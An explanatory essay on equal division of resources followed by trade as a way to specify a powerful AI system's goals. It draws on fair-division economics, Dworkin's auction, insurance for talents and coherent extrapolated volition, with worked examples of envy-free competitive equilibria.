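# Equal division of resources followed by trade as a specification of AI values

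## The proposal and the terms it needs

Equal division followed by trade is a rule for deciding what a very powerful AI system should aim at when it has to serve many people who want different things. Each person starts with an equal share of the future's resources (land, energy, matter, computing power), and people then trade until no further exchange would help everyone involved. The AI takes the result as its goal. The rule uses methods from the economics of fair division, which studies how to split goods among people with equal claims to them. It addresses a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want.

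A sufficiently capable AI system could shape the whole future, and someone has to choose the direction. A developer might choose their own values. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) gives three reasons why someone might not. They may lack the power, because other people will build the system. They may object on principle that imposing their values on everyone is coercive and undemocratic. Or they may recognize that when many people try to impose their own values, they end up fighting over who builds the system.

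If the aim is not to be one person's, an obvious substitute is whatever people would agree to. But what someone will agree to depends on what they would have if they refused, so any account of a hypothetical agreement has to say where the parties start. One candidate is power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* makes the case by way of war: two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement to fighting, and the settlement will fall roughly where each side's chance of winning puts it. On this view the strong get more of what they want in any compromise, whatever our intuitions about an equal say. As a forecast of how armed parties behave, that may well be right. Equal division is not a forecast. It stipulates a start that owes nothing to who would win a fight, and it has three steps:

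1. List the claimants. A claimant is whoever receives a share: usually a person, though one can also treat a system of values, such as a moral theory, as if it were a person.
2. Give each claimant an equal share of all future resources.
3. Let exchange settle the rest, so that what claimants end up with depends on what they want and on what others will give for what they hold.

The AI might work out from people's preferences which trades they would make, and pursue that outcome directly. Or it might protect each person's share and let people trade for themselves.

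A society described in *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates the last two steps. A million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill either with simulations of themselves or with something everybody values, perhaps civilizations of happy people. Self-interest favours the simulations, but everyone would be better off if they all switched to what everybody values, so they could all gain from a deal to do so. Most trades are smaller, and the basic terms are easier to learn from a smaller example.

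### Two people and a valley

Suppose Ada and Ben have equal claims to a valley with ten plots of forest and ten of farmland. Ada likes wilderness and values one plot of forest as much as two of farmland. Ben wants to farm and values one plot of farmland as much as two of forest.

A *preference ordering* is a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, with ties allowed. Ada ranks ten plots of forest above five of forest and five of farmland, and ranks that mix above ten plots of farmland. Ben ranks the three in the opposite order. An *endowment* is what a claimant holds before any trade. Equal division gives Ada and Ben five plots of forest and five of farmland each. Ada then offers her five farm plots for Ben's five forest plots. Ben accepts, and each ends up with plots they rank above the equal split.

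The new division is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that nobody can improve it for one claimant without making another worse off. Ada would now want at least two plots of farmland for a plot of forest, and Ben would give no more than half a plot. The original split was inefficient because there was a swap that both preferred. But efficiency is a weak requirement. Giving Ada the entire valley is also efficient, because any improvement for Ben would come at her expense. Any fairness in the final division must therefore come from the equal start and the terms of the exchange. The terms matter because if Ada had given only three farm plots for Ben's five forest plots, he would still have gained slightly and she would have gained a great deal. Economists usually set the terms through common prices and equal budgets, an arrangement they call competitive equilibrium from equal incomes.

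Rankings of sure outcomes leave out risk, so they don't show whether Ada would rather keep five plots of each kind or toss a coin for the whole valley. *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility* is a numerical scale built from such choices. On a scale where getting nothing scores 0 and getting the whole valley scores 1, Ada's equal share has a utility of 0.7 if she is indifferent between it and a lottery that gives her a 70 per cent chance of everything and otherwise nothing. Ben minds risk less and is indifferent at 50 per cent, so his share has a utility of 0.5. This doesn't mean that Ada is happier with her half than Ben is with his, because the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. As Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, infinitely many utility functions represent the same preferences, and one can turn any of them into any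 other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. If getting nothing scores 10 and the whole valley scores 110, Ada's share scores 80, and she would still make all the same choices.

In bargaining theory, the *disagreement point* is the utility each party gets if talks fail. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating over the tariff it will charge on European Union goods while it prepares to join. If the two sides cannot agree, the old tariff stays and the country remains outside. The disagreement point is how much each side values that outcome, expressed as a pair of numbers. Either side can cause the outcome by refusing to agree, so neither has reason to accept anything worse. If Ada and Ben each keep an equal share when talks fail, the disagreement point is 0.7 for her and 0.5 for him. If the valley goes to a stranger instead, it is zero for both.

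The last term is *idealized preferences*, which are what a claimant would want with more knowledge and reflection. Suppose Ben wants the farmland because he thinks crops will grow there, but salt has ruined the soil. An AI that computes the trade from his present ranking will give him ten useless plots in exchange for forest he would have kept had he known about the salt. An AI that uses his idealized preferences will not make that trade. Idealizing clearly helps when Ben is wrong about the soil, but the benefit is less clear when the AI claims that, after long reflection, he would no longer want to farm at all.

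### Things held and levels of utility

The starting point of an agreement can be a list of things or a list of utilities, and the choice matters. As a list of things, Ada and Ben's start is five plots of forest and five of farmland each. Anyone can see that this is equal without knowing what either of them wants. When shares contain different things, equality is harder to judge, and economists use the envy test, which a division passes if no one prefers another's share to their own. As a list of utilities, Ada and Ben's start is 0.7 and 0.5 respectively, which leaves out what plots each of them has.

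Once the analyst has made that translation, the solution can depend only on the utilities, not on the plots themselves. In Nash's model of bargaining, as Kıbrıs notes, two negotiations with the same feasible utilities and the same disagreement point count as the same problem and must have the same solution, however different they are physically. Economists call this property *welfarism*, and some have criticized bargaining theory for it. If all the numbers match, the solution is the same whether Ada's 0.7 comes from a fair half of the valley or from land she seized last year.

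An equal start is also hard to define in terms of utility. Utilities of 0.7 and 0.5 cannot be compared directly, because a different choice of unit for Ben would turn his 0.5 into 0.7. The two scales need a convention that makes them comparable, such as scoring nothing as 0 and everything as 1 for each person. Choosing that convention is then a moral judgment about what counts as an equal start, as choosing equal plots was before. Utility also depends on tastes, so if Ben comes to love forests, his endowment stays the same but his utility from it may change, and with it the point from which he bargains.

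An endowment determines a disagreement point, which is the set of utilities the claimants get if each uses their own share without trading. Many endowments can produce the same disagreement point, so the holdings can't be recovered from the utilities alone. A method that works from the utilities may also reach a different outcome than trade would. The best known such method, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. Its choice can change with one claimant's attitude to risk, even when the goods and everyone's ranking of them stay the same.

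### From fair division to equality of resources

The economist Duncan Foley introduced the envy test in 1967, defining an allocation as equitable if no participant envies another. The test was appealing because each person judges all the bundles by their own ranking, so no one has to compare Ada's happiness with Ben's. In 1974, Hal Varian combined the test with efficiency and connected both to markets in which everyone has the same income. A large technical literature followed. *Fair Allocation Rules*, Thomson's 2007 survey, covers comparison with equal division and the absence of envy under separate headings, among several ways of judging whether an allocation is equitable.

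Philosophers took up the idea in 1981, when Ronald Dworkin published a two-part essay on economic equality. In the second part he defended equality of resources, the view that justice requires people to have equal means but not to end up equally satisfied. He imagined shipwrecked people who bid for an island's goods with equal stocks of clamshells. The journal editors who later introduced Varian's assessment of this work wrote in their *Editors' Note* that Dworkin's ideal relied heavily on envy-free allocation, which Foley and Varian had worked out. So both economists and philosophers had taken equal shares seriously as a standard of justice well before anyone proposed them as a goal for a machine.

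### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the best-known attempt to base an AI's aim on what everybody wants, Yudkowsky (2004) took a different approach. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by doing what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more the people we wished to be, and had grown up further together. In the simplest case, a man named Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but his *volition* is for B, so giving him A does not really help him.

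Most cases are harder than Fred's, and Yudkowsky named three ways an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, when the person might end up wanting any of several things. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today, who might accept it at once or find it incomprehensible. The AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, and it should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity toward one narrow future. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might prevail over a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, because coherence is not a majority vote. These rules were provisional, and before finishing the essay he had moved some of them from the AI's starting design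 to possible later additions.

The essay contains no rule for dividing resources among people, and no trade. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else, which gives people equal voices in one collective decision but leaves open what each of them will hold. The nearest thing to a dispute over property involves a man called Dennis, who thinks fairness means that he should own the world. The essay replies that a third party, forbidden to put their own name in Dennis's place, would never advise the programmers to listen to him, which rejects his very unequal division without recommending an equal one.

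He considered giving every individual their own wish, and his objection to that applies fairly directly to equal shares. He thought individual volition might make sense as a final arrangement, but not as the first one. A collective process can decide to split into individual ones, but individuals who each control only their own part cannot rewrite the rules that define who counts as an individual and how the parts affect each other. The programmers would therefore have to get those rules right for all time on the first attempt. His hard case was infants, because an AI that extrapolated only an infant's own wishes might never turn it into what the rest of us would call an adult. A defender of equal division can reply that claimants are free to form common institutions through trade. That helps where everybody consents, but does little for an infant whom the first list of claimants has already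 misdescribed. A defender can also present equal division as something the collective process might choose, which makes the objection much weaker.

A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, comes closer to the language of shares. It gives equal weight to every living person but none to animals, though people who care about animals can use part of their share of influence over the Earth's future to protect them. This is modeled on Nick Bostrom's moral parliament, in which a party may concentrate its limited influence on the decisions it cares about most. Each person therefore has a kind of endowment, but of influence rather than resources.

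The parliament also needs a baseline, which is what happens if negotiations fail. In Bostrom's original version, each party then has a random chance of becoming dictator. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg that this is a disastrous choice. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell scores −100 for its victims, the best future scores +1, and an empty future scores 0. For everyone else, the 1 per cent chance of hell contributes −1 to the expected score, and the remaining 99 per cent contributes at most 0.99. The baseline is therefore worth at most −0.01 to them, which is worse than an empty future, so the 1 per cent can demand all resources in exchange for doing no harm. Replacing the lottery with ownership would not obviously help, because a group that holds 1 per cent of all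 resources and is allowed to use them to hurt others can make much the same threat.

An unnamed commenter on the Arbital page considered what someone should do who became dictator of the world tomorrow and did not want to be a jerk. The commenter thought people could justifiably object both to redistributing all resources equally among living humans and to doing nothing. The commenter also doubted that everyone would naturally agree on equal weight for the living. Others might propose giving weight to all humans who have ever lived, to people who would exist in future generations, or to the rich in proportion to their present influence. An equal say would also drastically reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved in building AI, which seems unlikely to win their cooperation. This is the argument from power again, and equal division has no internal answer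 to it, because the rule only defines a fair start and still depends on someone with the means to impose that start wanting to do so.

Recent writing on AI has taken more interest in markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly among AI agents that act for people. In one of their scenarios, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users, and the one that gives way receives virtual currency to spend on something its user cares about more. On a much larger scale, the policy scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* has supplementary material on what type of auction should determine who gets how many galaxies, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

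## What is divided, and what makes shares equal

A galaxy is an awkward unit for measuring shares. A probe might reach one of the nearest stars within a century or two. A distant galaxy may contain a hundred billion stars, but nothing launched from Earth could reach it for millions of years, and much could go wrong on the way. If Ada receives a nearby star and Ben a distant galaxy, Ben has far more matter and energy. But if Ada cares mainly about the next thousand years, she would refuse to swap.

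Giving Ada and Ben identical bundles, each with half the star and half the galaxy, avoids the problem. Nobody has to know what either of them wants. But some things are useful only whole, and Ada would own half a galaxy she has no use for. A weaker physical standard, which Thomson calls no-domination, requires only that no claimant get at least as much of every good as another claimant and more of some good. An observer can also check this without knowing anyone's preferences, but almost any division passes. If Ada gets one pebble from a nearby moon and Ben gets the galaxy, neither dominates, because each has something the other lacks.

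Defining equal shares by market value allows the bundles to differ. The star and the galaxy are equal shares if they sell for the same price. But market value is a fair measure only when buyers have equal purchasing power, because prices depend on who has money. If the richest buyers want nearby stars, a star will cost more than it would if everyone could bid, and shares that are equal at those prices will reflect the old distribution of wealth.

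Foley's envy test uses preferences instead of prices. Ada envies Ben in this sense if she would swap bundles with him, regardless of how she feels about him. Thomson notes that Jan Tinbergen had already described the test in 1953, after developing it in conversation with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest.

People who start with equal shares can still envy each other after trading. If a third claimant, Cal, joins Ada and Ben in a larger valley, each might start with five plots of forest and five of farmland. Cal has the same tastes as Ada, but Ada gets to Ben first and swaps her farmland for his forest. She now has ten plots of forest, Ben has ten of farmland, and Cal still has five of each. No further swap would help, since Ben has no forest left to trade and Ada wants the same things as Cal. The outcome is efficient and nobody is worse off than under equal division, yet Cal would rather have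 Ada's bundle. Thomson reports that when there are only two claimants and both like some variety, neither envies the other if both are at least as well off as under equal division.

### Dworkin's auction

Cal's trouble is that he never got Ada's terms. Dworkin's castaways all get the same terms, because they buy at public prices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes the procedure:

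1. The castaways agree to share the island equitably, and agree that an equitable division must pass the envy test.
2. They appoint an auctioneer, who gives each of them the same number of clamshells. The shells have no use except in the auction.
3. The auctioneer divides the island's resources into lots and proposes a price for each.
4. Each castaway names the lots they would buy at those prices, within the limit of their shells.
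5. If a lot has no buyer, or more than one, the auctioneer changes the prices and asks again.
6. The auction ends when every lot has exactly one buyer and nobody wants to run it again.

At that point nobody envies anybody, because each person could have bought anyone else's lots with the same number of shells.

Dworkin needs the auction because some poor divisions pass the envy test. Suppose someone cuts down all the trees in the valley, then gives Ada and Ben ten plots of farmland each. Neither envies the other, but Ada can still complain that clearing the forest had already favoured Ben's tastes. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, therefore treats the test as necessary but not sufficient for equal shares. If Ada could have bid on the valley while it still had trees, her liking for forest would have counted in the division.

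Even an auction can leave it unclear who should get what. Say Ada and Ben each have 100 shells to spend on a star, a galaxy and a comet, none of which can be split. Ada mainly wants the star, Ben mainly wants the galaxy, and neither has any use for the other's favorite. Both would like the comet as an extra. If the star and the comet cost 50 each and the galaxy costs 100, Ada buys the star and the comet, and Ben buys the galaxy. If the galaxy and the comet cost 50 each and the star costs 100, Ben gets the comet instead. At either set of prices, every lot sells and neither person envies the other, so an AI computing the result would need another rule to decide who gets the comet.

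The prices matter to Dworkin because they measure opportunity cost, which is what other people give up when one person takes something. *Dworkin’s Auction* (2022), a set of Pomona College course notes, gives two aims for a share, which should respond to the wishes of the person who gets it and to those of the people who go without it. Identical bundles fail the first aim, and making everyone equally satisfied fails the second, because a person with costly ambitions would take more from everyone else. An auction meets both aims because the buyer chooses the goods and the price rises with what others would have paid for them. A tiny flat in Manhattan and a large ranch in Wyoming can therefore be equal shares.

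By this measure, the star and the galaxy are equal shares if they would fetch the same price among claimants with equal budgets. That depends on who else is bidding. If a million more people arrive who all want nearby stars, Ada's shells buy less than before, although neither she nor the star has changed. On Dworkin's view that is correct, because more people now go without what she holds. Anyone who thinks it unfair that Ada is worse off because her tastes are popular will have similar doubts about leaving people worse off for having expensive tastes in general.

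### Does equality need a market?

The philosopher Joseph Heath has argued that Dworkin misunderstood his own auction. According to Heath, the auction and the envy test have no conceptual connection, and Dworkin did not appreciate how idealized the conditions for his result are. If Heath is right, a commitment to equal resources creates no presumption in favour of markets.

Heath is right that a division can be free of envy without an auction, since nobody envies anyone when all the bundles are identical. The connection between envy-freeness and markets is much closer when the division must also be efficient and there are a great many claimants. Thomson describes a theorem that Varian published in 1976, for an economy with a continuum of people whose tastes vary gradually from one to the next. If an allocation is efficient and envy-free, and the bundles change smoothly from person to person,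 it must be one that a market with equal budgets would produce. Roughly, this is because each person has neighbours with nearly the same tastes. If one of two neighbours had noticeably more to spend, the other would prefer that person's bundle. Neighbours must therefore have equal budgets, and because a chain of neighbours connects everybody, all budgets must be equal.

The theorem requires a varied population as well as a large one. Copying Ada and Ben four billion times would not be enough, because there would still be a gap between the two types. The condition is at least plausible for eight billion real people. The connection is therefore a mathematical result about large populations, which is consistent with Heath's claim that it is not a conceptual one.

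His complaint about idealization matters more in practice. The usual proofs that clearing prices exist assume that people like mixtures at least as well as extremes. A claimant whose project needs a whole star and gains nothing from half of one violates this assumption. Thomson reports that when such preferences are common, there may be no allocation that is both efficient and envy-free, and that in some economies every efficient allocation fails even the no-domination standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the auctioneer would always find the right prices, and suggests treating the intended outcome itself, a free market in which everyone has the same wealth, as the standard of justice. That suits an AI that computes an allocation without holding an auction, but it does not help if no such outcome exists.

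Varian (1985), in *Dworkin on Equality of Resources*, was more generous. He wrote that economists had already examined many of Dworkin's ideas with considerable insight but tended to write for other economists, and he praised Dworkin for making the ideas accessible to a wider audience. Arnsperger (1994), in *Reformulating Equality of Resources*, names the two ideas most closely connected with Dworkin's criterion: an envy-free distribution and a competitive equilibrium from an equal split. Heath's criticism defeats the claim that nobody can say what an equal share is without a system of market exchange, but these two ideas can still be used to define equal shares and check them.

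### What goes into the pool

Someone has to decide which resources are for sale before anyone can bid on them. Matter and energy are the obvious candidates. *Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026), a short online sketch, shows how one might define a share. Each person owns one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy output, which is about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly two thousand times the power that all of humanity uses today. Anyone whose solar panels collect more than their share must rent the extra from other people, who each set a price for their own share.

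The pool has to include positions in space as well as energy, because the places where people collect energy are not interchangeable. Panels in a tight orbit around the Sun cast shadows on everything further out, and panels in the wrong place would darken an inhabited planet, for which the sketch suggests heavy fees. A reader who commented on the sketch had been thinking of dividing the surfaces of planets in the same way, and noticed that plots of Mars are even less interchangeable. The pool also has to include times, because if Ada wants to use energy now, energy in a thousand years is no substitute.

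Future computing power probably doesn't need a separate entry, because computers are made of matter and run on energy, and a pool that already contains all matter and energy would count them twice. Existing data centres are different because they already have owners, which raises the question of how to treat existing wealth. Williams and Otsuka, in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, quote Dworkin's remark that his auction "would have no appeal" if the castaways had struggled ashore with different amounts of money to bid with. One remedy is to put existing wealth into the pool, and another is to leave it with its owners but bar them from bidding with it. The second lets people keep their homes and savings, and the inequality it preserves may look trivial next to a share of the Sun. But if one company owns the only rockets that can reach the new resources, it can charge everyone else for access,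 and their equal shares will be worth much less.

Some philosophers try to separate what people made from what they found. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hillel Steiner's proposal that each landowner should pay the rental value of the site into a global fund, excluding any value added by labour. The owner of a solar farm would then pay for the sunlight but keep the value of the panels. Steiner admits that the result depends on what counts as natural. Writers have proposed adding gifts from earlier generations, laws, the community's productive capacity and even well-functioning markets to the common stock. Under the widest of these definitions, very little would count as made by anyone alone.

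### Talents and insurance

Talents are harder to divide equally. Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, discusses Dworkin's example of Adrian and Claude, in which Adrian can grow far more food than Claude with the same effort. If talents stay out of the auction, Adrian will end up with more, and Claude will envy his combined resources and talent. If the auctioneer also sells the right to each person's labour, other people will bid heavily for Adrian's, because whoever owns it owns the vegetables he grows. To keep it, Adrian must spend most of his clamshells, and he gets little in return if he then writes indifferent poetry instead of farming full-time. If he loses the bidding, someone else directs his work. Claude can buy the right to his own labour cheaply, because few others want it, and do as he likes, so Adrian may now envy Claude. Dworkin calls this the *slavery of the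 talented*, and he keeps talents out of the auction because of it.

Thomson reports that, more generally, once people differ in productivity, an allocation that is both efficient and envy-free may not exist, even under standard assumptions about preferences and technology. Some egalitarians would still auction talents. In *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004), Miriam Cohen Christofidis denies that the talented would envy the untalented in such an auction, or that the auction would enslave the talented in particular. She concludes that leaving talents out creates an inequality egalitarians cannot justify. One could also say that Adrian isn't a slave, but has a taste for poetry that leaves other people with much less food. Brown defends Dworkin by arguing that people have a right to choose among kinds of work while keeping a decent standard of living, and that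 an auction of talents would deny Adrian that choice.

Since people can't transfer their talents to one another, Dworkin compensates those with less talent, and he uses imaginary insurance to decide how much. He distinguishes *option luck*, which is how a deliberate gamble turns out, from *brute luck*, which is how other risks turn out. He thinks people should bear the results of option luck but not of brute luck. A person who could have insured against a fire and chose not to has taken a gamble, so the loss is a matter of option luck. Someone born blind never had the chance to insure. Dworkin therefore asks what cover the average person would have bought if everyone had faced the same chance of blindness. The state collects the premiums as taxes and pays out to people who are blind.

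In the insurance for talents, the castaways know what they can do but not what it will earn. They insure against earning less than a level they choose. If the premium were flat and the cover high, someone who turned out to have a film star's talents would have to act full-time to pay it, which is slavery again. Dworkin expects people to prefer premiums that take an increasing percentage of what they actually earn, which leads him to a progressive income tax. Under that tax, Adrian can write his poems and pay little because he earns little.

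Payouts, by contrast, depend on what a person *could* earn, and Brown objects to this. In his example, both Jane and John insure at the thirtieth percentile of income, which is just enough for a decent life. Jane could earn at the eightieth percentile and pay 75 per cent of her income in premiums, or she could work part-time, earn at the thirtieth and pay 25 per cent. John can reach the thirtieth percentile only by working as hard as he can at his best-paid trade. If he works less, he earns too little for a decent life and receives no payout, because he could have earned the insured amount, so he lacks the freedom that Dworkin took care to give Adrian.

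The Pomona College notes raise two more basic worries. Nobody actually chose this insurance, so it is unclear how it could turn brute luck into option luck, and the average policy might pay a disabled person too little to live on. The economist John Roemer proved that no scheme in Dworkin's framework meets four modest requirements. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, these are that no other scheme should make everyone better off, extra resources should make nobody worse off, people with the same preferences and abilities should get the same resources, and the scheme should not harm those it is meant to help. This result damages the treatment of talents far more than the auction of the island. If machines came to do nearly all productive work, differences in earning power would matter less, so the problem of talents would shrink. Disability would still matter, because some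 people need more resources than others to live equally well.

### Claims on dates and events

One can describe every resource in the pool as a claim that, like insurance, depends on what happens. In the 1950s the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu defined a good by its physical kind, its date, its place and the circumstances in which it is available. A unit of energy at the nearest star in the year 3000 is then a different good from the same unit in the year 4000, and a unit in 3000 *if a probe reaches the star* is a third. People can trade such claims now, before anyone knows whether the probe will arrive.

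Trade can then accommodate differences in impatience. Ada and Ben each hold ten units of energy for this century and ten for a million years from now. Ada would give up to three late units for one early unit, while Ben values early and late units equally. If she gives him her ten late units for five of his early ones, she ends up with 15 early units, and he ends up with 5 early and 20 late. Both are better off by their own standards.

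People can trade risk in the same way. Suppose a star will certainly yield 40 units, and a galaxy will yield 100 if a probe reaches it, which has a 50% chance of happening. With half of each, Ada and Ben would both get 70 units if the probe arrives and 20 if it doesn't. Ada is cautious, so she sells Ben 20 of the units she would get on success for 10 of the units he would get on failure. She will now have 50 or 30, and he will have 90 or 10. Her average falls by five units, but her worst case rises from 20 to 30. Trade cannot protect everyone, though, because there will be only 40 units to share if the probe fails. People can also lose by trading on mistaken beliefs. If Ada wrongly feels certain that the probe will arrive, she will sell her claims on failure for almost nothing, unless the AI works from her idealized preferences and corrects her first.

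Dated claims also help with an objection from Dworkin. He rejected *starting-gate* theories, which require equal resources at the outset and accept whatever follows, as "hardly a coherent political theory at all". He argued that if justice demands an auction on the day the castaways land, it should also demand one a year later. Equal division followed by trade looks much like a starting-gate theory, but if the first division includes claims on every later date, there is no later stock left to divide again. In a million years Ben will have 20 units and Ada none, because she sold hers. Dworkin's own answer is similar. He applies the envy test to people's work and resources over time, so that a person who chose leisure has no complaint against one who worked. Neither answer covers differences that nobody had a chance to trade over, such as unequal talents or being born after the auction closed.

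Philosophers also disagree about whether equality before an event is enough. Dworkin holds that people should be "equally situated with respect to risk", and Williams defends him. Otsuka thinks that equality of resources also concerns how things turn out. If everyone faces the same risk of a terrible illness that no one can treat or insure against, those who fall ill still end up with much less through no choice of their own. He also argues that if equal chances were enough, it would be fine to hand out unequal piles of clamshells at random, so long as everyone could insure against getting a small pile, yet Dworkin thought unequal piles would ruin the auction.

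The same question arises if the universe is raffled off with one ticket per person. Everyone has an equal chance of becoming the sole owner of everything. Whether this differs much from equal division depends on when people can trade. If they can trade tickets before the draw, cautious people can pool theirs and recover something close to an equal share, while people who enjoy gambling keep their own. If they can trade only after the draw, the winner is the only person with anything to sell.

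### Why the shares should be equal

A definition of equal shares is not yet a reason to want them. One argument begins with ownership:

1. Nobody now owns the distant galaxies or most of the Sun's output.
2. Nobody made these things or has any other special claim to them.
3. When many people want something to which none of them has a special claim, each should get an equal share.
4. So everyone should get an equal share of them.

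The first two premises are believable for galaxies, less so for data centres and hardly at all for talents. The main disagreement is over the third. John Locke, whom Robert Nozick follows with reservations, thought a person could come to own an unowned thing by mixing labour with it, so long as there was "enough, and as good" left for others. On that view, an unowned galaxy is available to whoever gets there first. Nozick showed how vague the rule was by asking whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he simply assumed natural resources begin unowned, though they could equally be regarded as owned in common or jointly owned in equal shares. So the fact that nobody has yet claimed the galaxies does not decide between Locke's view and equal division. Equal division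 also does not follow just from treating people as equals, since John Rawls would allow unequal shares whenever the inequality most benefits the worst off.

The case for equal shares depends partly on timing. *Splitting the Sun Equally* concedes that if a company managed to collect even a tenth of the Sun's unused light today, energy would become very cheap and almost everyone would gain, so a law of equal entitlements might only get in the way. Locke's rule does latecomers little harm while there is enough and as good for everybody. The case for equal shares, or at least equal rents, becomes much stronger once the good orbits are full, because latecomers then lose a great deal under that rule.

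A second argument for equal shares is that rivals could agree on them even if none would have chosen them alone. Rivals over an AI's values, like states on the brink of war, do better to settle than to fight. But they have to settle on the same thing, and people who can't negotiate every detail tend to pick the option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point or Schelling point. Equal shares stand out because they are simple. An outsider could also check an AI's instructions for equal shares more easily than for a long list of special terms.

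Two rivals can both gain from an even split. If the stronger side has a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight that would destroy half of everything, it can expect 35 per cent of the original total by fighting, and the weaker side can expect 15 per cent. Any settlement that gives the stronger side between 35 and 85 per cent is better for both. An even split falls inside that range, and the rivals may choose it because it is simple. But a 70–30 split is also fairly easy to think of, and so is leaving property where it is now. People who agree on equality may still disagree about whether it means equal votes or equal resources, and whether animals and future people count.

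With eight billion claimants, however, a developer with a 10 per cent chance of winning the same destructive fight expects 5 per cent of everything, which is 400 million equal shares. Sceptics therefore expect a bargain among a few powerful people, some of them speaking for nations, with terms that reflect their power. They add that governments extended votes and rights partly because they needed ordinary people's work, and may not need it once machines can do it. Defenders of equality reply that a very unequal bargain would give many people reason to reject it and race for control themselves, though this is a danger only if the people left out are strong enough to race.

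The convergence argument is stronger if the powerful have modest wants. One nine-billionth of the Sun would support what a commenter on *Splitting the Sun Equally* calls a life of "absurd luxury", so a developer who wants only comfort would be foolish to risk that in a war. But the same share would be far too small for one who wants to fill every galaxy with monuments.

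## How trade from equal shares settles an allocation

Rivals who agree on equal shares still have to choose how to trade them. They could haggle in pairs, bargain in groups, or buy and sell at public prices, and each method can lead to a different outcome from the same shares. Economists who study fair division mostly use competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI), and Dworkin's auction describes one way people might reach it.

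### Prices, budgets and demand

Suppose there are *n* claimants and a fixed supply of several goods, which people can divide as finely as they like. Each claimant has a budget of 1 in a currency that is worthless outside this market, as the clamshells were. Every good has one price, the same for everybody. A claimant's *demand* is the bundle they like best among all those that cost 1 or less, and if several bundles tie, any of them will do. A set of prices and an allocation form a CEEI if:

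1. every claimant receives a bundle they demand, and
2. the market clears, meaning that the bundles add up to exactly the supply of each good.

Thomson's version has no currency. Each claimant owns an equal share of every good, and their budget is the value of that share at the going prices. This is equivalent to giving claimants one unit of currency each, because if *n* people each spend 1 and together buy the whole supply, one *n*th of the supply costs 1.

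A CEEI is envy-free for the same reason as Dworkin's auction. Each claimant could have bought any other claimant's bundle with her own budget. An equal share of everything also costs no more than her budget of 1, so nobody is worse off than under equal division.

The proof that a CEEI is Pareto efficient is longer, and it assumes that claimants always want more of something:

1. Suppose another division of the same goods would make Ana better off and nobody worse off.
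2. Ana's new bundle must cost more than 1, or she would have bought it already.
3. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least 1. If Ben's cost less, he could buy it and spend the change on something extra. He would then be better off than with his old bundle, which was supposed to be the best he could afford.
4. The new bundles therefore cost more than *n* in total.
5. But they contain the same goods as the old bundles, at the same prices, and the old bundles cost no more than *n*. So there is no such division.

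The third step fails for people who can reach a point where they want nothing more. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that would fit a forest and a marsh. Eve values the forest at 6 and the marsh at 2. Dan has no use for the forest and dislikes the marsh. If the forest costs 3/2 and the marsh 1/2, Dan loses nothing by spending his whole budget on two-thirds of the forest, which leaves Eve with the other third and the marsh. The market clears, but Dan owns land that is useless to him and that Eve wants. The paper repairs the definition by also requiring each claimant to spend as little as possible on a bundle they like best. Dan then buys nothing, and Eve gets both.

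Neither the definition nor the proofs depend on how strongly anyone prefers one bundle to another. If we doubled or squared all of Ana's utilities, she would still rank the bundles in the same order and buy the same things. *Competitive Equilibria with Unequal Budgets* (Andelman, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Two people want a single divisible good, and the whole of it is worth 1 to one of them and 99 to the other. With equal budgets they get half each, for utilities of 0.5 and 49.5. Equal utilities would require giving 99 per cent of the good to the person who values it at 1. The difference in how much they value the good does not affect the CEEI allocation, because both people want as much of it as they can get.

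### Three people and twelve units

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cat have equal claims to six near units of resources and six distant ones. Ana would give up three distant units for a near one, so the utility function 3N + D fits her preferences, where N and D are the numbers of near and distant units she holds. Ben and Cat have the opposite preferences, which fit N + 3D. Equal division gives each person two units of each kind and a utility of 8.

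Ana meets Ben first and swaps her two distant units for his two near ones. She now has four near units and he has four distant ones, and both have a utility of 12. Cat still has her original share, worth 8. No further trade would help, because Ana has no distant units left to offer and Ben wants the same things as Cat. The outcome is therefore efficient, but Cat envies Ben because she would value his bundle at 12, the same problem Cal had in the valley.

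Now suppose they buy at public prices instead, with a budget of 1 each. The market clears when a near unit costs 1/6 and a distant unit costs 1/3. Ana would get a utility of 18 from spending her whole budget on near units, or 3 from spending it on distant ones, so she buys all six near units. Ben and Cat would each get 6 from near units or 9 from distant ones, so each buys three distant units. Their utilities are 18, 9 and 9. Ana would value Ben's or Cat's bundle at 3, and they would each value hers at 6, so nobody envies anyone else.

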